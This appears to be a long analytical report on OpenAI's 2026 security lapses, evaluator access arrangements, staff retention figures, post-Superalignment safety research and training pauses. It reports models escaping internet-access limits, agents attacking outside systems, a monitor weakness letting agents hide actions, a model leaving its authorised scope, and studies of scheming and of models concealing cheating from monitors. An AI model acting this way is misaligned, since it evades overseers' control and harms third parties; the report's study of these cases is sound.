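OpenAI had good reason to worry about spies. On 13 October the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on a charge of planting an audio recorder, allegedly hidden in toilet paper, in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described in a Reuters report carried by NDTV, he had also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company.

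Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that employees had been warning its leaders about weak security since before ChatGPT's release in 2022. The company kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see details of projects they didn't work on. Three people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the closed environments where it tests new models. In July a security firm used one of Anthropic's models to break into employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the shared repository.

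OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories, and that the shared repository did not contain the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It also said it now regularly reviewed its internal tools. One person told Reuters that in August an executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

Some of the strongest demands for secrecy have come from people worried about safety, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 after he shared a document with outside researchers. Someone who thinks an AI model could be dangerous has good reason to keep it away from foreign governments and to want independent experts to examine it. These aims conflict because every expert who learns how the model works could leak that information, even by accident. A description of a new design may also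 be short enough to remember, so keeping files on company laptops doesn't fully solve the problem.

The weaknesses Reuters described had little to do with outside evaluators, though. Limiting what employees can see would reduce the risk of leaks without stopping METR's work. It might also help the company trust METR, because the company would know who had seen each secret.

Anthropic announced its own arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' internal design. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. METR can say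 publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers and needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison flatters Anthropic, which chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement, because a bank can't choose its regulator or remove its examiners.

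METR's access at OpenAI was narrower or less well defined than at Anthropic. METR had carried out the limited Hugging Face inquiry, and in late October OpenAI said researchers from METR and Redwood had assessed its safety systems in a pilot. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Anthropic's arrangement also permits redactions, so they alone don't make OpenAI's worse. It matters more whether OpenAI has agreed in advance on what it may remove, and whether METR can object publicly.

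Neither arrangement fully answers Balesni and Korbak's question. Whether people can monitor a model depends partly on its architecture, which Anthropic hides from METR. Evaluators could still look for warning signs, such as a model that solves much harder problems than its predecessor while writing far less, but they would be guessing at the cause. An agreement among labs has the same problem, because a promise to avoid certain designs means little unless the companies can describe those designs and somebody can check that they keep it.

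A company could let one or two evaluators inspect the architecture on its premises and publish only whether the model does substantial reasoning that people can't read. This would reveal much less than a technical report, though rivals could still learn something from the answer.

### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson also resigned from OpenAI's safety systems team that autumn. During his three and a half years at the company, he helped write its release rules and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. Soon afterwards he published an essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*.

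He mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems and improving their safeguards as problems appear. *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in The Indian Express reports that he wanted precautions more like those in nuclear power and aviation. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise.

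The Israeli business newspaper Globes describes one of Robinson's examples. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI improved its security, but a model in training later got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically. Robinson also noted that a configuration error at Anthropic had disabled some of its safeguards, so he did not think the problem was unique to OpenAI.

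Trial and error works when people can recover from the errors. If each major launch had a 1% chance of an irreversible failure, 12 launches would carry a total risk of about 11%. Nobody knows the real figure, and OpenAI could reply that releasing weaker models first teaches it to avoid such failures in stronger ones. Robinson argued that this approach is no longer good enough once a single failure could be irreversible. He wanted new science that could establish whether models behave safely when nobody is watching, before companies build much more capable ones.

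The comparison with nuclear power has limits, because engineers understand how a reactor fails far better than anyone understands a large AI model. Backup systems help most when engineers know which failures to guard against. But the failed shutdown was a fairly ordinary engineering problem, and the nuclear industry has a lot of experience with such problems.

OpenAI told reporters that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. Robinson's job gave him a good view of how carefully the company prepared its releases, so his criticism deserves more weight than a general warning about AI. None of the three news reports attributes his resignation to the dismissals.

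### Are staff afraid to speak?

The dismissed researchers say OpenAI has created a chilling effect. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now "afraid to talk to third parties" and to raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that anyone at OpenAI who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

This evidence is second-hand, and the three have an interest in showing that their dismissals did harm. They also probably heard mostly from friends and people who were upset, since an employee who thought OpenAI was right to dismiss them would have little reason to get in touch. Even an accurate count of frightened people would be hard to interpret, because a small group might include most of the people who deal with outside evaluators.

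OpenAI's claim that its researchers debate safety every day, often in highly critical terms, is not independent evidence either. Even if it is true, staff may still have avoided talking to outsiders, because the dismissals gave them much clearer reason to fear outside contact than to fear arguing in a meeting. The protest over Brockman's donations is consistent with this. Employees criticised the company's president on Slack without any reported punishment, but they were arguing about politics and didn't need to discuss a model's design with outsiders.

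Staff could become more cautious even if OpenAI dismissed the three for a serious violation. Employees who don't know what the three did can't be sure how to avoid doing the same, so their safest choice is to talk to METR only when a manager is present. Korbak has asked AI companies for clear rules on how employees may deal with auditors. Such rules would help honest staff whichever side is right about the dismissals.

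In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees publicly defended Altman within days of his dismissal. The Journal reported no similar campaign for the three researchers in its account, published about three weeks after they lost their jobs, although Wang had urged employees to take a stand. Employees may have been afraid to speak up, or they may have trusted the investigation, or most may have barely known the researchers. Altman's supporters also had a job offer from Microsoft.

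Better evidence would come from comparing how often the same employees contacted outside evaluators or reported concerns before and after 1 October. OpenAI has some of the records needed, but it would be judging itself if it made the comparison. The day before Anthropic announced its arrangement, METR proposed that AI developers let evaluators interview staff privately. If OpenAI agreed, METR could ask employees whether they had stopped raising concerns, though its role in the dispute makes it an awkward interviewer.

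## What retention, hiring and morale figures can show

METR would need OpenAI's permission to interview OpenAI staff privately. Without such access, outsiders can only count arrivals and departures, mostly using LinkedIn profiles. News reports often treat these counts as a measure of how content a lab's staff are.

### How many people stay for two years

The best-known figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that manages about $3 billion and invests in AI companies. It looked at people who had joined a company at least two years earlier and counted how many had stayed for at least two years.

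If people are equally likely to leave in each year, the yearly attrition rate is 1 minus the square root of the two-year retention rate. For Anthropic, with two-year retention of 80%, this is 1 − √0.80, or about 11%.

| Company | Still there after two years | Implied yearly attrition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

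The assumption of a constant rate is probably wrong. Some employers give new staff no shares until they have worked for a year, so recruits may wait until then to leave. A company that lost 5% of its recruits in the first year and 16% of the rest in the second would also keep 80% after two years. Recruits also seem to leave more often than long-serving staff. SignalFire (2026) put yearly attrition among all engineers at 12 large technology companies, including Meta, at about 9%, less than half the rate in the table for Meta's recruits.

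SignalFire's data covered 2023 and 2024 and came from profiles that people write themselves, which seldom show whether someone resigned or lost their job. Meta's figure covers the whole company because its AI staff have no separate LinkedIn page. Some people who had left DeepMind may have appeared to still work there. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) says DeepMind reportedly paid some researchers to do nothing for six to 12 months while keeping them from joining rivals.

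Anthropic's group must also have been small. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that the company had only 85 employees at the start of 2023, and anyone hired much later could not have completed two years by the end of 2024. In a group of 100, chance could easily move the retention rate by eight percentage points in either direction. Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind therefore means very little, but its 13-point lead over OpenAI is probably real.

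High retention doesn't necessarily mean high morale. OpenAI reportedly offered bonuses of more than $2 million, and in some cases $20 million or more in extra equity, to stop people joining Ilya Sutskever's new company. Anyone who took the offer raised OpenAI's retention rate, whatever they thought of its leaders. SignalFire credited Anthropic's retention partly to the autonomy it gives staff, but LinkedIn profiles don't show why people stay.

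Anthropic's behaviour in 2025 gives that explanation some support. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* reports that Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's highest offers because this would be unfair to equally talented colleagues who hadn't received one, and that he said people were staying anyway. But Amodei is not a neutral source, and some employees who stayed may have been waiting for their shares to vest.

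### Movement from OpenAI to Anthropic

SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. For DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire doesn't explain how it calculated these ratios. "More likely" suggests that it compared each engineer's chance of moving, but it may have just divided the number of people who moved one way by the number who moved the other.

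Suppose, hypothetically, that OpenAI has 3,000 engineers and Anthropic has 1,000. In one year, 80 move from OpenAI to Anthropic and ten move in the opposite direction:

80 ÷ 3,000 = 2.7% of OpenAI's engineers

10 ÷ 1,000 = 1.0% of Anthropic's engineers

The ratio is 8 to 1 in people but only about 2.7 to 1 in rates. The assumed company sizes are fairly realistic, since Pasricha reports 770 employees at OpenAI and 300 at Anthropic in late 2023. Using the early 2023 figures of 375 and 85, the ratio in rates would be about 1.8 to 1. These figures count all staff, so the true adjustment for engineers could be larger or smaller.

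Anthropic still does better than OpenAI, and a lack of vacancies at OpenAI can't be the reason, because OpenAI added about 395 people in 2023 and Anthropic about 215. But some of Anthropic's staff had already left OpenAI because they distrusted its leaders, so they were unlikely to go back. Many others had joined too recently to have earned much equity. The ratio may also depend on very few people. If 16 engineers left OpenAI for Anthropic and two went the other way, two more moves to OpenAI would halve the ratio.

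### Hires for each exit

A second set of figures comes from Zeki Data (2025), a British company that claims it can use its records of technical talent to predict how innovative a company will be, so it has an interest in persuading people that hiring figures matter. In August 2026 it gave Nolan an analysis of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. The analysis relied on public information and may have missed some people.

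According to Zeki, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. The ratios for 2025 were 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic.

DeepMind was therefore still growing. The starting figure may be too high, because Google merged its Brain research group into DeepMind in April 2023 and Zeki may have counted some transferred staff as hires. The latest figure covers a quarter that hadn't finished when Zeki compiled its data. DeepMind's share of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa also fell, from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. But a lab's share can fall because rivals open offices nearby, even if it hires as many people as before.

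Two of the losses reported at DeepMind look less dramatic once hiring and elapsed time are taken into account. Nolan reports a net loss of specialists in language and multimodal models, because they made up 19.2% of the people who left over 12 months but only 15.6% of those who joined. If DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, though, it would have lost about 19 specialists and hired about 31 for every 100 departures, a net gain. She also reports that 13 of the 29 people named on the AlphaFold2 paper have left since it came out in 2021. That is about 11% a year, close to the rate in the table for DeepMind's recruits. The number of exits was ordinary, but they included John Jumper, and losing him may matter more than losing several of the others.

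Hire-to-exit ratios depend on growth as well as on how many people leave. If two labs each have 100 researchers and lose ten in a year, and one hires ten while the other hires 100, their ratios are 1 to 1 and 10 to 1, even though researchers were equally likely to leave either lab.

Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction for this. Since 2022, Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by 97%. At that rate, 100 staff at Anthropic would become 252 in a year. If the company hired 22 people for each one who left, a net gain of 152 would mean about seven exits, or 4% of the average headcount. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 21 exits, or 14%.

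Neither percentage is precise, because growth in 2025 may have differed from the average since 2022. But they suggest that Anthropic was losing people more slowly and that its high ratio didn't come only from rapid hiring. Both percentages may make retention look better than it is, because many employees at a fast-growing company are in their first few months, when few people resign.

SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) gave a much lower ratio for Anthropic, reporting that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were adding engineers two to three times as fast as they were losing them. SignalFire counted people with standard engineering titles, such as software and data engineers, and excluded ambiguous titles. Zeki included research scientists and "members of technical staff", a vague title that AI labs give to many researchers and engineers. Zeki's figure also covered all of 2025,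 while SignalFire published in August. Both ratios could be correct if, for example, a lab hired 220 researchers and lost ten (22 to 1) but hired 100 software engineers and lost 40 (2.5 to 1).

I doubt this explains the whole gap. 凤凰网科技's *又一顶级华人研究员离职！人效比只有Anthropic一半，OpenAI后院起火* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts Anthropic's headcount at 940 at the end of 2024, up from Pasricha's 300 about a year earlier. If 11% of an average staff of 620 left, or about 68 people, the company must have hired about 708, roughly ten for each exit. SignalFire's own retention rate therefore implies well over three hires per exit in 2024. Its search for standard titles may have missed many of Anthropic's recruits.

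The choice of measure can also change which company looks best. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) praised Meta for hiring two engineers for each one who left over the past year. In May, SignalFire had reported that Meta had the lowest two-year retention rate of the four companies in the table. Three months after Semafor's article, Yann LeCun told colleagues he was leaving. A company that hires thousands of engineers can have a high ratio of hires to departures even if a small research group inside it loses many of its researchers.

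### Was the loss of OpenAI's safety staff unusual?

Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that about 14 of the 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had left by August 2024. SignalFire's data imply an annual attrition rate of 18% for OpenAI. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a year and take about three years to lose 14. If each person decided independently, the chance of losing 14 or more in one year would be about 1 in 3,000.

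The researchers who left OpenAI didn't decide independently. They worked for the same leaders, many of them belonged to the team that OpenAI dissolved, and one departure may have led to others, an effect called turnover contagion.

In an extreme hypothetical case, the 30 people form five groups of six, and each group either stays or leaves together. If each group has the same 18% chance of leaving, the expected loss is still five or six people, but the chance of losing 14 or more rises from about 0.03% to about 4%.

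The loss was still far above ordinary attrition. The comparison may slightly understate the gap, because SignalFire's data for 2023 and 2024 already include some of the turmoil at OpenAI. But the number of exits alone can't show why people left. Exits from OpenAI's other research teams in the same months would show whether safety staff had a particular problem.

### Which evidence on morale deserves most weight

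An anonymous internal survey is the best evidence if most staff answer it and trust that managers can't identify them. It includes people who would never talk to a journalist, and the company can ask the same questions again. But if 60% of staff respond and 80% of those say they have confidence in the leaders, the share among all staff could be anywhere from 48% to 88%, depending on the views of those who didn't answer.

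Hiring can also change a survey's average without anyone changing their mind. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and about 8,000 in October, according to 凤凰网科技, so at least 44% of the October staff had joined since March. A company can choose which results to publish, so outsiders would also need to see the questions and the response rate.

A staff letter shows the minimum number of people willing to support its text, but much less about what else they believe. For example, two of Sam Altman's critics signed the 2023 letter demanding his return.

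I would rank named testimony slightly lower as evidence of morale, although it is often better evidence of what an executive said or did. A witness under oath can describe particular events and answer questions about them, but may know little about how hundreds of colleagues felt. A witness may also have a stake in the case, as Altman did when he testified that morale rose after Elon Musk left OpenAI, because Musk was suing him.

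Reporters' interviews with unnamed employees are weaker evidence than testimony because readers can't judge who is speaking, but a good reporter can confirm that the sources work at the company and compare their accounts. The accounts of ten current and former OpenAI employees in a Financial Times report, reprinted by The Irish Times, are good evidence that some researchers were frustrated, but they don't show how many. The same applies to what DeepMind employees told Nolan about sinking morale. Mark Chen denied the OpenAI account under his own name, so he is accountable for the denial, but that doesn't make him a better judge of how people outside the favoured teams felt.

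Employer-review sites may collect more opinions, but they may be unable to confirm that a reviewer worked in research, or at the company at all. Angry people have a reason to write, and so do people whose managers have asked them for a good review. A sudden change in the ratings may be worth investigating, but the average score is weak evidence about a research team of 30.

Anonymous posts on social media are the weakest evidence. On 22 November 2026, four days after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 to poor reviews from early testers, an X user wrote that a friend at OpenAI had described a terrible, nearly depressed atmosphere. The user thought it might be the company's worst week ever. 凤凰网科技 reports that the post got 3.21 million views.

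The friend may exist and may have been right, but readers know neither the user nor the friend, and can't tell whether the friend was describing one team or the whole company. The number of views has no bearing on whether the claim was true. Even an accurate account of a miserable week after a bad launch would be poor evidence of low morale, since people can be disappointed for a week and still trust their leaders and want to stay.

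凤凰网科技 also cites a post by Tibo, product lead for OpenAI's coding tool Codex. He wrote that everyone was playing with something an internal model had made, that nobody was working, and that the company might never recover. He was probably joking, and someone in a cheerful office could have written the same post, though the article treats it as a sign of trouble.

The article's evidence of instability includes the departures of two researchers, which became known within about three weeks: Xi Yin, a theoretical physicist, and Ruochen Wang, who had led work on ChatGPT's voice feature. Both may be serious losses for their teams. But with a staff of 8,000 and the 18% annual departure rate implied by SignalFire's figures, OpenAI would lose more than 100 people every month.

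## What happened to safety work after the departures

Attrition figures show how many people left a lab, but not what happened to their work. They may have restarted it at a rival, or their former colleagues may have continued it. A lab can also change its spending on safety, or its rules for stopping a release, for reasons largely unrelated to the resignations. At OpenAI, most of the research survived, and the number of safety staff is largely unknown. In 2026 the company repeatedly halted its own training.

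### The Superalignment team's research

Nobody could directly test whether people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so the Superalignment team had a small model supervise a large one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), the researchers trained a small "teacher" model on correct answers and had it label new questions. They then trained a much larger "student" on those labels, mistakes included, and measured how far it surpassed its teacher:

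gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 78% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 60% of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. When GPT-4 was the student and the teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, GPT-4 performed at roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to the real problem.

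Seven of the paper's twelve authors had left OpenAI by the end of August 2024: Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov and three of the researchers on Goldman's list (Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu). This line of research mostly moved away from OpenAI too. Leike and Burns continued it at Anthropic. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), they and their colleagues had a model label examples itself by searching for answers that were consistent with one another. On several tests this worked as well as training on correct labels, but it can only bring out ideas the model already has. Other researchers have studied the theory. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows mathematically that the student's errors depend heavily on how accurate the teacher is and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. It also warns that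 a student trained for too long can learn its teacher's mistakes.

OpenAI continued its research on critics, models that point out flaws in another model's work so that a person can judge work they would struggle to check alone. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained mainly to review code. Evaluators preferred its comments on naturally occurring errors to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that a human had rated "flawless". It sometimes invented bugs, but a person working with it reported invented bugs less often than it did alone.

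*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, which trains models to point out errors in code, came out in June 2024, weeks after its co-author Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. OpenAI later applied the idea in an automated reviewer for code that its models write, described in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a 2025 post on its alignment blog. *DeepCritic* (2025), from Renmin University of China, applies the same idea to mathematics.

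OpenAI and Anthropic both continued to study the internal features of their models. A model processes text as long lists of numbers, few of which mean anything individually. Researchers train a second network to break these lists into features, patterns that each correspond to a recognisable idea. In June 2024 OpenAI published *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, in which Leo Gao and his colleagues extracted 16 million features from GPT-4. Sutskever and Leike were co-authors, but both had already left. Anthropic had published a similar result for one of its models the month before. That work came from the group led by Chris Olah, who had left OpenAI in 2020, so it did not depend on anyone who left in 2024.

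*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, showed that training a model on bad advice about one narrow subject could make it behave badly in general. A feature associated with villainous characters helped predict when this would happen.

Leike's new colleagues also took up the Superalignment team's idea of testing alignment methods on models deliberately trained to misbehave. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), one group at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, and four other teams tried to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its internals or training data, failed. Leike and Kirchner were among the paper's many authors, but Anthropic already employed other people interested in this problem and might have run the experiment without them.

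The larger Superalignment programme stopped, and no later team at OpenAI has publicly combined its deadline, reserved share of computing power and plan for an automated alignment researcher. The methods survived partly because they were useful for current products, while a plan for controlling systems that don't exist yet had no commercial use.

### Scheming and monitorability

Two other lines of safety work grew at OpenAI after the departures. The first is on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its makers did not intend. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained models to read and reason about a set of rules against covert behaviour before acting. Covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% of test cases for OpenAI's o3 model and from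 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

These figures probably overstate the improvement. The trained models recognised more often that someone was testing them, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. A model that behaves well because it has noticed a test may behave worse in ordinary use.

Monitorability became a research subject because reasoning models write out their steps. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to read the reasoning of a more capable model and catch it cheating on programming tasks. When they penalised the model for writing about cheating, it still cheated but often stopped mentioning its plans. Bowen Baker and Gao, two of the five *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* authors who had stayed, worked on this paper, which again used a weaker model to supervise a stronger one.

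The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, surveyed OpenAI for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In its answers, OpenAI reports that it now includes monitorability tests in the safety documents it publishes with its models. It also reports finding in the spring that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models during training. It fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that the models had become harder to monitor.

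Companies could select which of three principles they supported in the survey. OpenAI selected only the one about avoiding training that might teach a model to disguise its reasoning. The other two were about avoiding reasoning people can't understand and disclosing how training affects a model's reasoning. OpenAI had not promised to avoid less readable reasoning techniques, but its answers don't prove that it had already chosen the one The Information later reported in Astra.

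OpenAI continued its research on monitorability after dismissing three specialists, Korbak, Balesni and Wang, in October 2026. In November, the company said that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and studies what affects it. The dismissals may have reduced its contact with outside experts.

### Staff and computing power

No frontier lab publishes a yearly count of its safety researchers, and OpenAI has published no figure to update Kokotajlo's 2024 estimate of its own. His starting figure of roughly 30 AGI safety staff would have been about 4% of the company's 770 employees at the end of 2023. To keep that share of the 8,000 employees it had in October 2026, OpenAI would have needed more than 300 safety staff. Much of its growth was in sales and products, so safety staff as a share of research staff would be a fairer measure, but nobody has published that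 either.

The dispute over the preparedness team shows how little one can learn from a team's name. Constantin reports that nobody appeared to have lost a job when OpenAI divided the work among existing teams by subject. OpenAI said that the leaders of work on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. A biologist may do the same tests under either arrangement. The risk is that each leader will assume another is responsible for cases that cross subjects, such as a model that uses hacking skills to obtain biological data.

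The evidence on computing power is better, but it covers only one kind of safety work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds an overhead of roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, which is the computing power models use to produce output. If a lab has 100 units of computing power and monitors 30 units of inference, monitoring takes about six. The overhead is therefore much less than a fifth of OpenAI's total computing power, so it can't show that the company belatedly kept its 2023 promise to Superalignment.

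OpenAI also said it was moving safety and alignment experiments into its new, more secure research environments before other work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes this period as a shift of resources towards safety. OpenAI did shift resources to monitoring, but monitoring also lets it resume training after an incident. Giving more chips to a project that didn't help it release its next model would be stronger evidence of a shift towards safety, but OpenAI hasn't published figures that would show whether it did this.

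Some money has gone outside the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the OpenAI Foundation would invest at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as a core focus. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba moved to the foundation to lead that work. Outside grants can pay for independent tests, but recipients can't examine an unreleased model unless OpenAI allows it.

### Testing time and the release rules

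OpenAI gave testers less time as competition increased. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some staff and outside groups had only days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. This is plausible for tests that a computer can mark, but less so for those that need a biologist to judge whether a model's advice would help someone make a weapon.

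The 2024 departures probably didn't start the trend toward shorter safety testing. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week before Sutskever and Leike left the company. Rushed testing may have contributed to their exits, or competition may have caused both. No lab publishes the number of days testers get with each model, so outsiders can't compare OpenAI with a lab that kept its safety staff.

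OpenAI has also changed its Preparedness Framework. Under the first version, from December 2023, the company could not continue developing a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. The 2025 version requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, which leaves more to the judgment of OpenAI's leaders. It also drops persuasion from its tracked risks and allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

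Losing safety staff may have made these changes easier, but the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or withdrawn promises to pause unilaterally. Anthropic did so even after hiring several researchers who had left OpenAI, so competition explains the weaker promises better than departures do.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The new framework leaves the Preparedness Framework in place for practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI can still rewrite that framework when it likes, and in August it said it would revise it again to cover training as well as deployment.

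### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped work at least five times in the summer and autumn of 2026. The table draws on the company's posts and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

| 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Stated reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Use of frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet | The attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI cleared workloads one at a time |
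| From 7 August | Internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules | Astra might have "Critical" hacking abilities | Many workloads were still paused on 18 August |
| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks | To secure research environments and extend monitoring | The largest planned run stayed on hold |
| 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A research model gained limited internet access | Work resumed on 1 October |
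| Autumn | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More time needed to meet safety standards | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and labs rely on it to make models better at long tasks. OpenAI said that the summer's security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the two pauses with known lengths lasted 14 and 11 days. The company gave up one release by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, but kept its competitive position.

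OpenAI also gave staff some new authority over work in progress. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This authority may be easier to use than a veto over a release, because the people on duty don't have to persuade the chief executive first. But it depends on the system detecting the breach, and METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. OpenAI said it had since patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

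### Why OpenAI stopped

Incidents are the best-supported explanation for why the companies stopped work. OpenAI stopped some work immediately after discovering the Hugging Face attack, and again when another model reached the internet in September. Anthropic also paused some evaluations that summer after its models had broken into outside systems. OpenAI had lost many safety staff and Anthropic had hired some of them, yet both stopped work after similar failures.

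The August restrictions on Astra had a different cause. OpenAI said Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face attack. Staff had tested its hacking abilities and could not rule out that it met the Critical threshold. In that case, the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after 25 more days of evaluation, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold.

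Safety staff influenced at least one of these decisions, through a written rule and a test result. Some people who had worked on the rules were no longer involved in the tests, but the rules still applied. Executives might have interpreted an uncertain result less cautiously if their agents hadn't attacked another company the month before. GPT-6.1 Astra may be a similar case. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The public record doesn't show whether testers, executives or Kolter's committee proposed holding it back.

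There is little evidence that staff protest caused the pauses. Employees had signed a petition for a slower pace, but no report describes a threat to resign over the training runs that OpenAI stopped. Private objections might still have contributed, and internal messages from July and August would show whether managers were responding to them.

Outside pressure had already changed release dates. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, so officials could assess it. In June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of release. OpenAI's executives therefore had reason to think the government would intervene if they did not act themselves, and a second attack would have been risky for a company preparing to sell shares. This pressure has since grown.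 *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. By December OpenAI had also agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, according to *AI #197* (thezvi). Both measures came too late to explain a decision made in August.

### Independent gradings

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most detailed regular comparison of safety practice across labs. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute gave them public documents and companies' survey answers. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. The earlier scores below come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

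| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C−) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 0.65 (F) |

Journalists could report a fall in OpenAI's grade because it had a C+ in the winter 2025 edition, but its score of 2.28 was just short of the 2.30 needed for another C+. If five experts graded each area, two of them each raising one grade by a single step would have closed the gap. OpenAI's score was also higher than a year earlier.

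The scores don't follow departures closely. Meta's score rose in the year it cut AI staff and lost LeCun. xAI's score fell sharply as its founders and several safety staff left, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. This is consistent with departures damaging safety work, but for the first time xAI also didn't return the survey, so the experts had less evidence in its favour.

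The index has other limits. The institute can't verify what companies tell it, and it admits it may undervalue safety culture, which is probably what departures affect most. The index's evidence ends on 3 June, before any of the pauses. Some indicators measure agreement with the institute's own aims. Companies can lose credit for not answering its survey or not endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Mistral, a French company that came last, objected that the method doesn't suit its open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

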